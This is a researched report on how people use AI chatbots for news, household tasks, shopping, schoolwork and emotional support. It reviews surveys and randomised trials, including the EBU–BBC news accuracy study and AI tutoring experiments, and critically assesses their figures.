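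An EBU–BBC study of AI assistants found at least one significant problem in 45% of their answers about the news, though not all of these answers were false. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other chatbot in the study, which the EBU (2025) attributed largely to poor sourcing.

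The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a similar, earlier BBC test to 37% in the BBC's part of the 2025 study, according to the EBU. All four companies have since released newer models, so the 2025 error rates are a poor guide to current ones.

The test also can't show whether people would be better informed without chatbots, because the journalists didn't mark newspaper articles or pages of search results in the same way. And the journalists worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, which may have made them stricter.

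Broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the test regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Smaller audits have pointed to a different weakness. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could make conspiracy theories seem respectable. A reader would find this harder to catch than a wrong date, because each fact would be correct when checked separately.

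### How much people trust the answers

The volunteers in Enock and Margetts's British survey used chatbots far more than the general public. Between 63% and 70% of them at least somewhat trusted chatbots' accuracy on public services, elections, climate change, health and the law. On most topics, they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, but they trusted social media and traditional news less.

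The Reuters Institute's survey found that 6% of people in Britain trust answers from AI chatbots, Press Gazette reported. It asked about news, while Enock and Margetts asked about information on particular topics and counted everyone who trusted it "somewhat". Enock and Margetts's volunteers also used chatbots heavily, which probably widened the gap between the results, because users are much more trusting. Worldwide, 44% of chatbot users trust the news chatbots give, compared with 17% of non-users. Good experiences may build trust, or trusting people may be more willing to try a chatbot, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

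The ranking of sources also differs between the surveys. Across the Reuters Institute's markets, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, 32% trust news from search engines, according to GIJN, and 20% trust news from chatbots, so the British volunteers' preference for chatbots over traditional news doesn't seem typical. In both surveys, people trust chatbots less than ordinary search.

People seem to accept AI summaries in search results more readily than chatbots. In 2025, half of the people who saw these summaries said they trusted them, although many checked other sources when the subject was health or politics, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. People are much less willing to let AI replace journalists. In the institute's 2026 survey of nine countries, only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

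Some people are somewhat suspicious of the news they get from chatbots. When they click through to an original article, they are more likely than users of search or social media to be checking a claim or finding out about its source. But a third of them also ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, and sourcing was the most common serious fault in the EBU's test.

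## Household tasks, shopping and free time

About two-thirds of the messages people send from personal ChatGPT accounts are unrelated to their jobs. People ask, for example, how to unblock a sink, what to cook or which washing machine to buy. It is harder to find out whether this has changed how they run their homes or spend their free time. The most ambitious attempt, a study of browsing on American home computers, found that leisure browsing rose when households started using ChatGPT, but its estimate of the rise is too large to take literally.

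### What people ask ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Search Engine Journal reports that they analysed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million for the whole study.

In practical guidance, unlike information seeking, ChatGPT tailors its answer to the user. A fitness plan can account for a bad knee and no access to a gym, and can change as the conversation goes on, whereas the number of calories in an egg is the same for everyone.

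Messages about household tasks are split among several topics in the study. How-to advice (8.5% of messages) counts as practical guidance, recipes (0.9%) and questions about products to buy (2.1%) count as seeking information, and a letter to a landlord counts as writing.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly, using a million messages a month from adults. The latest release runs to September 2026, and Rijo (2026) examined all of its files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

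| Topic | Example | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How to unblock a sink | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | A letter to a landlord | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Pictures and other media | A birthday card showing the family dog | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | A fault in a computer program | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Data* that seeking information accounts for about one message in five, roughly level with writing. The share for seeking information has grown less than suggested by the 2025 study, which reported a rise from 14% to 24% in a year. Together the three main topics now make up about 70% of messages. Pictures account for some of the rest, and people also send more messages just to chat or express a feeling.

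### The shift away from work

Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Deming, a co-author of the study, wrote on his blog, forklightning, that the number of work messages grew 3.4-fold over the same period, while the number of other messages grew eightfold.

More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work ChatGPT messages came from changes within groups of people who had joined at the same time. The growth therefore came mostly from existing users finding more uses for ChatGPT outside their jobs, and less from newer users being more interested in personal matters.

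In OpenAI's newer figures, the non-work share rises from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The 67.8% is not comparable with the earlier 73%, so the lower number doesn't show that people went back to using ChatGPT for work. OpenAI revised the earlier months when it enlarged its sample, and the two series already differ by almost five points in the summer of 2024. Chance can't explain a gap that large in samples of this size, so OpenAI must have changed which accounts it includes or how it sorts their messages.

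The figures also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. When an employer buys a business subscription, its staff may move their work messages there, and those messages drop out of the data. The same happens when programmers switch to Codex or another company's tool. Some of the fall in work use and much of the fall in technical help may therefore come from people changing products. This matters less for household use, since few people would ask household questions through an account their employer manages.

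About three-quarters of messages on the free plan are unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on the cheap Go plan.

### How reliable is the sorting?

The 2025 study used a language model, GPT-5, to sort each message by topic and purpose, and no researcher read the messages. The model's input included up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, which helps with a message such as "make it shorter", but nothing about the user's job or education. A request to explain compound interest looks the same whether it comes from a trainee at a bank or someone with a savings account.

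Chatterji and colleagues checked the sorting by comparing the model's choices with human judgement on 149 chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The sample is small enough that, if the model and a person agreed on half the cases, chance alone could move the result by about eight percentage points either way. The human reviewers also often disagreed with one another, so some messages may have no right answer to compare with.

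These weaknesses affect the exact shares more than the trends. OpenAI still sorts messages using the same written instructions, so any consistent confusion between topics should affect every month about equally. Writing's share has fallen by more than a third since July 2024, which is too much to be explained by a few ambiguous messages.

### Asking, doing and expressing

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. In "asking" messages, the user wants information or advice, as in "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" In "doing" messages, the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, as in "Write a shopping list for five dinners without meat." In "expressing" messages, the user wants neither, as in "I finally finished the garden fence and I'm so pleased with it."

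About 49% of messages were classed as "asking", 40% as "doing" and 11% as "expressing". "Doing" was more common at work, where it made up 56% of messages in July 2025, and nearly three-quarters of those were writing tasks, according to a passage from the study quoted in Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*.

The line between asking a chatbot for information and telling it to produce something is blurred in places. Someone with leeks and eggs in the fridge might ask what to cook or tell ChatGPT to write a recipe, and get almost the same reply. But the distinction helps to explain what a chatbot can change at home, because ChatGPT can do most of the work of complaining to the gas company by drafting the complaint, while a person who asks how to bleed a radiator still has to do it themselves. Since asking is still the largest use outside work, any time people save at home is likely to come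 much more from finding things out faster than from having fewer chores.

### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI's records cover only conversations, so they can't show what people do with any time they save. Blank and colleagues could study this, at least on home computers, using browsing records from Comscore, an American audience-measurement company. Comscore gives households free software and other rewards for installing a program that logs the websites they visit. The data covered more than 200,000 households from 2021 to 2024, but the main results come from the 42,886 that the economists could follow from 2022 to 2024.

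A language model labeled about 160,000 websites as productive, leisure or mixed. Productive sites include those for shopping, education, health and finding a job. Leisure sites include games, social media and streaming. The labels are rough because they apply to whole sites. Google counts as productive even when someone is looking up a film star, and so does Amazon when someone is browsing for fun. YouTube counts as mixed.

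By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had opened ChatGPT on their home computer at least once. Comparing how their browsing changed with how other households' did would not isolate ChatGPT's effect, because the same event can lead people both to use ChatGPT and to browse differently. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, may use ChatGPT to write cover letters, but would have spent hours on job sites and online courses even without it.

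### Using the past as an instrument

To get round this, the economists looked at households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They scored each household by the share of its browsing time spent on sites that ChatGPT could later largely replace, such as Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed. Households with high scores had more to gain from ChatGPT, and by the end of 2024, 20% of the top-scoring third had used it, compared with 12% of the lowest-scoring third.

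The score is what economists call an instrument, and it works somewhat like a lottery that makes some households more likely to use ChatGPT. A household's browsing in 2021 can't be a response to a job loss in 2024. So if high-scoring households changed their browsing more than low-scoring ones of similar age and income in the same area, the economists attribute the difference to ChatGPT.

A household with a score one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical gap between households) was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to take up ChatGPT, and its leisure browsing grew by about 4% more. If ChatGPT caused that whole 4%, the change must have come from the 2.5 extra adopters in every 100 households, and each adopter's leisure browsing must have risen by about 150 log points.

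Log points measure growth on a logarithmic scale. An increase of 150 log points multiplies the starting amount by about 4.5 (*e* to the power 1.5), which is more than a 150% increase. A household that had spent two hours a week on leisure sites would now spend about nine hours.

| Browsing time on | Change for adopters, using the 2021 score | Change for adopters, simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
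| Leisure sites | 4.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Productive sites, including ChatGPT | No change | 1.7 times |
| All sites | 3.5 times | 1.7 times |

Search sites' share of the total time fell by about 18 percentage points and news sites' share fell by four, while games' share rose by ten. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT makes productive tasks quicker and that households spend the time they save on leisure.

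In the half-hour periods that included a visit to ChatGPT, households spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, compared with about 55% for similar households that never used it. The sites that stood out most were Google, the school platform Instructure and the design tool Canva, so much of this activity was probably schoolwork.

### Could leisure browsing really rise 4.5 times?

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 times to 18 times. The finding of "no change" in productive time is just as uncertain, because the data are consistent with anything from a fall of around 60% to nearly a tripling.

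ChatGPT also accounted for only 0.4% of browsing across all the households at the end of 2024, and roughly 2.5% among those that had ever used it. It is hard to see how such light use could more than quadruple a household's leisure browsing, even if one minute with a chatbot replaces ten minutes of searching. The results for poorer households are stranger still, since taken literally they imply that leisure browsing rose more than ninetyfold.

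The browsing figures also don't fit the idea of saved time very well. Total browsing rose 3.5 times while time on productive sites stayed the same, so the extra leisure time didn't come from productive browsing. It must have come from activities the records don't cover, such as television, phone use, sleep or housework. A household that moved its evening entertainment from the television to the computer would appear to have gained leisure time, even though its total hadn't changed.

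The lack of phone data probably inflates the estimate as well. High-scoring households may also have been more likely to use ChatGPT on a phone, or to use another chatbot, and the study wouldn't count them as adopters. The same change in leisure would then be spread over more adopters, so the effect per household would be smaller. If there were actually twice as many extra adopters, the estimate would drop from 4.5 times to about 2.1 times.

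The 2021 score could also predict leisure browsing for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Many of the sites that raise it are for students. A household with a teenager doing schoolwork on the computer in 2021 would score highly, and if the teenager finished school in 2023 and began playing games on the same computer, leisure browsing would rise regardless of AI. Blank and colleagues adjusted for the broad kinds of site each household used in 2021, including educational ones. They also found that high-scoring households weren't already following a different trend in the year before ChatGPT's release, and that the change came mainly in 2024, when more of them were using ChatGPT. These checks help, but a change as gradual as a child growing up might not show in a single year before the release.

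The simple comparison does not support a shift towards leisure. Adopters spent more time on everything, and the productive share of their browsing rose by about one percentage point. This comparison may well be misleading, for the reasons the economists give, but because it shows no such shift, their main finding depends entirely on the instrument.

### From browsing time to efficiency

Using a model of how people divide their time, Blank and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. They couldn't observe this directly because the records show how long someone spent on a job site but not how many applications they finished.

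To estimate how people normally use extra time online, the economists compared wetter and drier periods, since rain keeps people indoors. When rain raised total browsing by 10%, leisure browsing rose by about 14% and productive browsing by about 9%. By that pattern, a household whose leisure browsing rose 4.5-fold should have spent about 2.8 times as long on productive sites, but its productive time hardly changed. The economists assume that the household still completed those tasks, only faster, and convert the gap into an efficiency gain of 176%.

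The lower figure assumes that ChatGPT also improves leisure browsing, by half as much. It also depends on how quickly extra time online loses its appeal. The economists couldn't measure this, so they used the middle of a plausible range. At the top of that range, the gain can shrink to about 1%.

The economists scaled these percentages by multiplying the logarithm of the speed-up by a number below one, about 0.16 in their preferred case. The percentages are therefore not ordinary speed-ups, although the paper compares them with gains of 25% to 56% in workplace studies. Without the scaling, the 76% becomes tasks done about 32 times as fast, and the 176% becomes more than 500 times. Every combination of assumptions in the paper's table gives a speed-up of at least about 23 times.

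Some individual tasks may come close to that. The economists give the example of a leaking tap, where two minutes with ChatGPT might replace half an hour of forums and videos. But an average of 23 times across everything people do on productive sites, including shopping and online courses, is not believable. The model derives this figure from the 4.5-fold rise in leisure, so any error in that estimate carries through to the result.

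American households used ChatGPT mainly alongside productive tasks, and those that took it up probably spent a smaller share of their time on search sites. They may have gained some leisure, but the study can't establish how much. People whose jobs involve AI may even have lost leisure. Blank and colleagues cite research by Wei Jiang and co-authors (2025), who found that workers in occupations more exposed to generative AI worked longer hours and had less leisure.

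### What would people want in return for giving it up?

Free chatbots add little to national income statistics, which mostly count what people pay for. Economists can instead estimate their value by offering people money to stop using them. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this with American adults at the end of 2024 and found that users would want $98 on average to go without generative AI for a month. With about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year.

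The figure of $98 a month suggests that many people get far more from these tools than companies' sales show, which is unsurprising when so few ChatGPT users pay. The typical user might not pay that much, though. People tend to ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and a minority who rely on AI for their income can raise the average well above what most users would accept. The figure also covers use at work.

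### Shopping with an assistant

Retail Dive (2026) reported from Amazon's earnings call that more than 350 million people used Alexa for Shopping, the company's AI shopping assistant, in the year to mid-2026. Amazon has since raised the figure to over 400 million. The assistant replaced Rufus in May 2026, so the total presumably includes people who used only Rufus. It also includes anyone who tried the assistant once.

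Amazon's other figures are better evidence of a growing habit. In the second quarter of 2026, the assistant had nearly twice as many active users as a year earlier and five times as many interactions, so the average active user interacted with it about two and a half times as often. But shoppers could raise that average by asking more follow-up questions, without buying anything more.

American customers who use Amazon's shopping assistant spend 40% more per order than those who don't, according to the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The difference probably reflects who uses the assistant more than any effect it has on spending. People have more reason to ask questions when choosing something expensive, such as a television, than when reordering toothpaste, and those who shop on Amazon often are more likely to come across the assistant. The same problem affects Jassy's statement that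 shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates, particularly since Alexa+ comes free with Prime. Amazon could measure the assistant's effect by hiding it from a random group of customers for a few months and comparing their purchases and returns with those of other customers.

Shopping is a small part of what people do with general chatbots. In a panel of American ChatGPT users, 6.9% of conversations showed an intention to buy something, and most of ChatGPT's responses named no brand (Southern, 2026, *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*). The 6.9% figure is about three times the 2.1% that Chatterji and colleagues recorded for questions about products, but the two aren't directly comparable. The panel figure is a share of whole conversations, and a person can show an interest in buying while asking about something else, such as how to stop a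 basement flooding.

It is less clear how many people let AI complete a purchase. OpenAI began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and agents can now fill a basket and pay. Amazon's user count doesn't separate people who let AI place an order from people who only asked about a product. In a Harris Poll from April 2026, 62% of people in the two youngest adult generations said they preferred to shop using AI tools, but that could include people who only use them to compare prices. The consultancy McKinsey and the trade group ICSC forecast that shopping through AI agents could bring in $1 trillion by 2030, but this is a guess about future behaviour.

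People have reason to be slower to let an AI agent pay for things than to let it search for them. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, while a bad order means a return, a refund claim or a taxi at the wrong address. Shops can also block outside agents, as Amazon has done with Meta's Muse, so even customers willing to let an agent buy for them may find that it can't.

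## Schoolwork and learning

Just over half of American teenagers and nearly all British undergraduates have used AI for their studies. Trials published in 2026 found mixed effects on learning. AI tools raised test scores in Sierra Leone and across 19 universities, but an AI tutor made little visible difference in Tennessee, and grades fell in Maryland classes that received one. Much of the variation seems to come from how teachers used the tools, how often students used them, and what the researchers measured.

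### Help with the work, or the work itself

The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. Chatbots helped 10% with all or most of their schoolwork, 21% with some of it and 23% with a little. Pew's figure for 2024 was 26%, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), but that question covered only ChatGPT, so the true rise was probably less than 28 percentage points.

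British students use AI even more. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), found that 94% used generative AI to support assessed work, up from 88% a year earlier and 53% the year before that. In China, a survey by the Mycos Institute, a higher-education research group, found that nearly 60% of university students and staff used AI tools at least several times a week and only 1% never did.

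Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues. The share rose and fell with the school year, so many of these users were probably students. The study left out users known to be under 18, so it provides little evidence about schoolchildren.

These surveys count students as AI users whether they ask a chatbot to explain photosynthesis or hand in an essay it wrote on the subject. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), HEPI's previous survey, lists explaining concepts, summarising articles and suggesting research ideas as the most common uses. In the same survey, 18% of students admitted putting AI-generated text directly into their work. The true share may be higher, since students have reason to hide it.

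In a Pew survey, 59% of teenagers thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. The figure was 76% among teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork themselves. These are impressions and don't show how many students cheat, since one well-known case can convince a whole year group that cheating is common.

### What a standard deviation means

Tests use different scales, so researchers report their results in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a class averages 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of the pupils will typically score between 50 and 70. In that class, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations is 2.6 marks, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would leave the same pupil ahead of only 36%.

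The size of a standard deviation depends on how much a group's scores vary. In the Tennessee trial, the same gain per term was 0.050 standard deviations measured against the remedial pupils in the comparison group and 0.040 measured against all pupils, whose scores varied more. The median gain in trials of school programmes is about 0.10 standard deviations.

### Four trials

| Place | Students | What they received | Effect in standard deviations |
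|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils in 48 classrooms | Teacher-led maths lessons with Google's tutor for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | About 2,500 pupils in 18 middle schools | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in remedial maths sessions over two years | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 students of 30 instructors | An optional chatbot on the course website for one semester | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |
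| 19 universities | 7,200 students in 55 classes | AI tools designed by their own instructors | +0.26 to +0.32 |

In a trial in Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's AI tutor in half of their weekly maths lessons, and pupils then took a test without AI. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the results in June 2026. It reported a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, which it equated with more than a year of typical progress, and found that stronger pupils gained most. Such conversions depend on how fast pupils normally learn. An American study discussed below equated 0.11 standard deviations with three months of progress, and at that rate the gain in Sierra Leone would be about seven months. The gain is close to the average of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 studies in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

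In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy, a free learning website, in Tennessee schools. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use it in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in maths. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. Pupils who took part for the whole second year gained an estimated 0.14 standard deviations.

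The AI may have contributed little to that. Each hour of practice in the trial raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations, while a separate study of Khan Academy without the tutor found 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. The comparison is indirect because the trial had no group using Khan Academy alone. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included other maths software.

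Nearly all the Tennessee pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages such as "idk". In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils didn't write to it noticeably more.

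### The puzzle in Maryland

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add a chatbot to their course websites in autumn 2025. The chatbot drew on the course materials and ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In courses with the chatbot, final grades fell, and students' recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents hadn't been to university.

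But Bartanen (2026) pointed out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students offered the chatbot used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the chatbot affected only its users, an overall fall of 0.29 standard deviations would require them to drop by about 1.9 standard deviations on average. That would take an average student to roughly the bottom 3%, which is not believable for people who mostly asked a few questions before an exam.

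Something else must therefore explain much of the fall. Instructors who had the chatbot may have changed how they taught or set fewer online activities. Chance is also a strong possibility, because instructors mark differently and, with only 30 of them, a few strict ones in the chatbot group could lower its average. The overall result is statistically weak, since chance alone would produce one that large up to one time in ten. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost said the study had no clear findings. The university has put off a wider release of the chatbot.

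### Why the results differ

Teachers in Sierra Leone made the tutor part of the lesson, while students in Maryland could ignore it. The trial at 19 universities gave teachers the most control. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Some built coaches that asked questions before giving answers, and others had students interview AI-simulated companies. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term.

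Li and colleagues attribute their positive result to this freedom, in contrast with tools that universities impose from above. But Maryland instructors could also choose the chatbot's materials and switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, and only two were using that mode at the end of the term. A willing instructor with technical support may matter more than permission to customise.

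Use also varied widely. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports on two American trials of an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of the children left to work alone never used it, even though they had time set aside, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week. A maths tutor called Goblins got more use in Arizona, where half of 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, but they chose or were told to practise more, so the tutor may not have caused the difference.

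Some of the remaining difference in results comes from how the studies measured learning. The Maryland study used final grades, which include coursework and participation. The 19-university trial used supervised exams, most of them on paper and the rest on monitored computers, and the Tennessee study used a broad national test. A test designed around a few weeks' lessons usually shows larger gains than a broad one, because it covers only what pupils have just practised. Results also depend on what the AI tutor is compared with. It has more room to help where ordinary teaching is weak or classes are very large, and less where students already have ChatGPT on their phones.

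The 19-university result has its own uncertainties. Instructors volunteered, and they both designed the tools and set the exams, so they could have focused the tools on exam practice. The plausible range for the class-level effect is 0.02 to 0.51. The study also excluded ten classes whose exams didn't reliably prevent AI use, under a rule that wasn't planned in advance. The rule was sensible because a student with a chatbot in the exam can score well without learning anything.

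### Better homework, worse exams

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, is the clearest demonstration that AI help can raise marks and lower learning. It reports an experiment with GPT-4 in Turkey in the 2023–24 school year. According to Tech & Learning, the researchers divided nearly 1,000 high school pupils into three groups for maths practice. One group had no AI, one had a chatbot that gave answers much as ChatGPT did, and one had a version told to give hints instead. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

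During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

Homework marks measure the finished answer, but pupils learn mainly from the effort of working it out. When a chatbot does the difficult step, the answer improves but the pupil misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide. A teacher who sees only the homework would conclude that the class is doing well, because the loss shows only when pupils take a test without the chatbot.

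GPT-4, now an old model, got only about half of these maths problems right. Current models make far fewer mistakes, so pupils are less likely to learn a wrong method from them. But more reliable answers are also more tempting to copy, so better models don't remove the problem.

Unrestricted access to AI doesn't always harm learning. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke with 334 university students, found that an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. The students were studying for an exam and were paid for good results, so copying answers while they studied was of no use to them. Pupils who just want to finish their homework do have a reason to copy.

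Grades at a large Texas university fit the same explanation. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed more than 500,000 grades from 2018 to 2025, according to aiX Weekly (2026). Grades rose in courses where AI could do much of the work, such as those heavy in writing or coding, but The Decoder reported no rise for oral presentations. Grades had been climbing at American universities long before ChatGPT, but more lenient grading across the board should have raised presentation grades too.

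### Bans, detectors and exams

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. Most Australian states also blocked it in public schools that year, before education ministers agreed to allow AI from 2024. The University of Hong Kong lifted a temporary ban within months. The school blocks did little to stop pupils from using ChatGPT on a phone or a home computer.

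Few leading universities banned ChatGPT in early 2023. Xiao, Chen and Bao studied the world's 500 top-ranked universities at that time in *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing* and found that fewer than a third had any ChatGPT policy. Among those that did, more than twice as many accepted it as banned it, so at most about one in nine of the 500 had a ban. By November 2026, Google was adding its Guided Learning tutor to Google Classroom worldwide while tightening the default limits on pupils' access to its other AI tools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*).

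In the 2024–25 school year, more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used software that estimates whether a text is AI-written, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group. Early detectors were unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 20 of 100 essays were AI-written, that detector would flag about five of them and about seven of the human-written essays, so most of the essays it flagged would be human-written.

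Stanford researchers found in 2023 that seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, whose plainer vocabulary resembled a chatbot's. Some newer detectors make far fewer mistakes, but they can't show whether a student used AI for the ideas and then wrote the text alone.

Universities have changed how they assess students. In HEPI's 2026 survey, 65% of students said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI, according to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now "near universal" amongst students*. Handwritten exams have returned at some American universities. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that campus shops' sales of "blue books", the booklets used for these exams, had risen by more than 30% at Texas A&M and by 80% at Berkeley over two academic years.

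The trial by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common supervised exams are. Of the 54 class terms that otherwise qualified for its analysis of learning, 44 had exams that reliably kept AI out. The courses were mostly quantitative, and such courses relied on exams before ChatGPT existed, so the share is probably lower in subjects traditionally graded on essays.

Oral exams are harder to count, because many are short conversations about a piece of coursework. Examiners can ask why a student chose an argument or a method, and copying an essay doesn't prepare the student to answer. But examining 200 students for 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, compared with two or three hours to supervise a written exam that they all sit together.

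## Health questions, personal advice and companionship

One in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, and a third of young people in a 16-country survey have used AI as a companion. In trials lasting three or four weeks, chatbots had little average effect on loneliness. People also ask chatbots many health questions, but in a large trial with models from 2024, people using a chatbot were worse at working out what might be wrong than people using their usual sources.

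### How common emotional use is

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. A few products, such as Replika and Character.AI, exist mainly for this and let people talk to invented characters, but people can also use a general chatbot as a companion.

Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support, and that fewer use them for companionship. Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reported that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. The centre's definition of social interactions also includes personal uses. Two-thirds of the people it counted had asked for health and lifestyle advice and 41% had asked about their finances, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center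 reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Many of them might not describe these requests as emotional support.

British figures depend just as much on the question asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

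Enock and Margetts found that 31% of weekly chatbot users turned to one for personal and emotional support at least occasionally. Women and younger people were more likely to do so. According to Ipsos, 35% of British adults use a chatbot weekly. If the same share of them seek this support, that is about 11% of all British adults, close to the American figure.

### Why so few messages are about feelings

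Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. This is a share of messages, not people, so it is consistent with a tenth of adults using chatbots for emotional support.

About half of American adults use chatbots, so the tenth who use them for emotional support are about a fifth of all users. If everyone sent the same number of messages and this fifth sent all the emotional ones, about 9% of their own messages would have to be emotional to make up 1.9% of all messages.

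Use is probably more uneven than that. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. If a tenth of the emotional-support users sent half of the emotional-support messages, the others would need to send only about five such messages in every 100.

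The calculation is only an illustration, because the message data come from ChatGPT users worldwide up to mid-2025, while Pew asked Americans about all chatbots in 2026. The result also depends on how messages were sorted, since a request for help wording an apology to a friend could count as writing. Even at 1.9%, ChatGPT users were sending roughly 340 million messages a week about relationships and personal reflection in July 2025, out of a total of about 18 billion.

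### Teenagers and young adults

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 between May and August 2026. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Most companion users rated the quality of the relationship as middling. Almost half of companion users in Australia rated it as high, compared with 12% in Poland.

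Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate*, 2026), so the one-third figure is approximate. A separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, also found that more than a third of respondents had an AI companion (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

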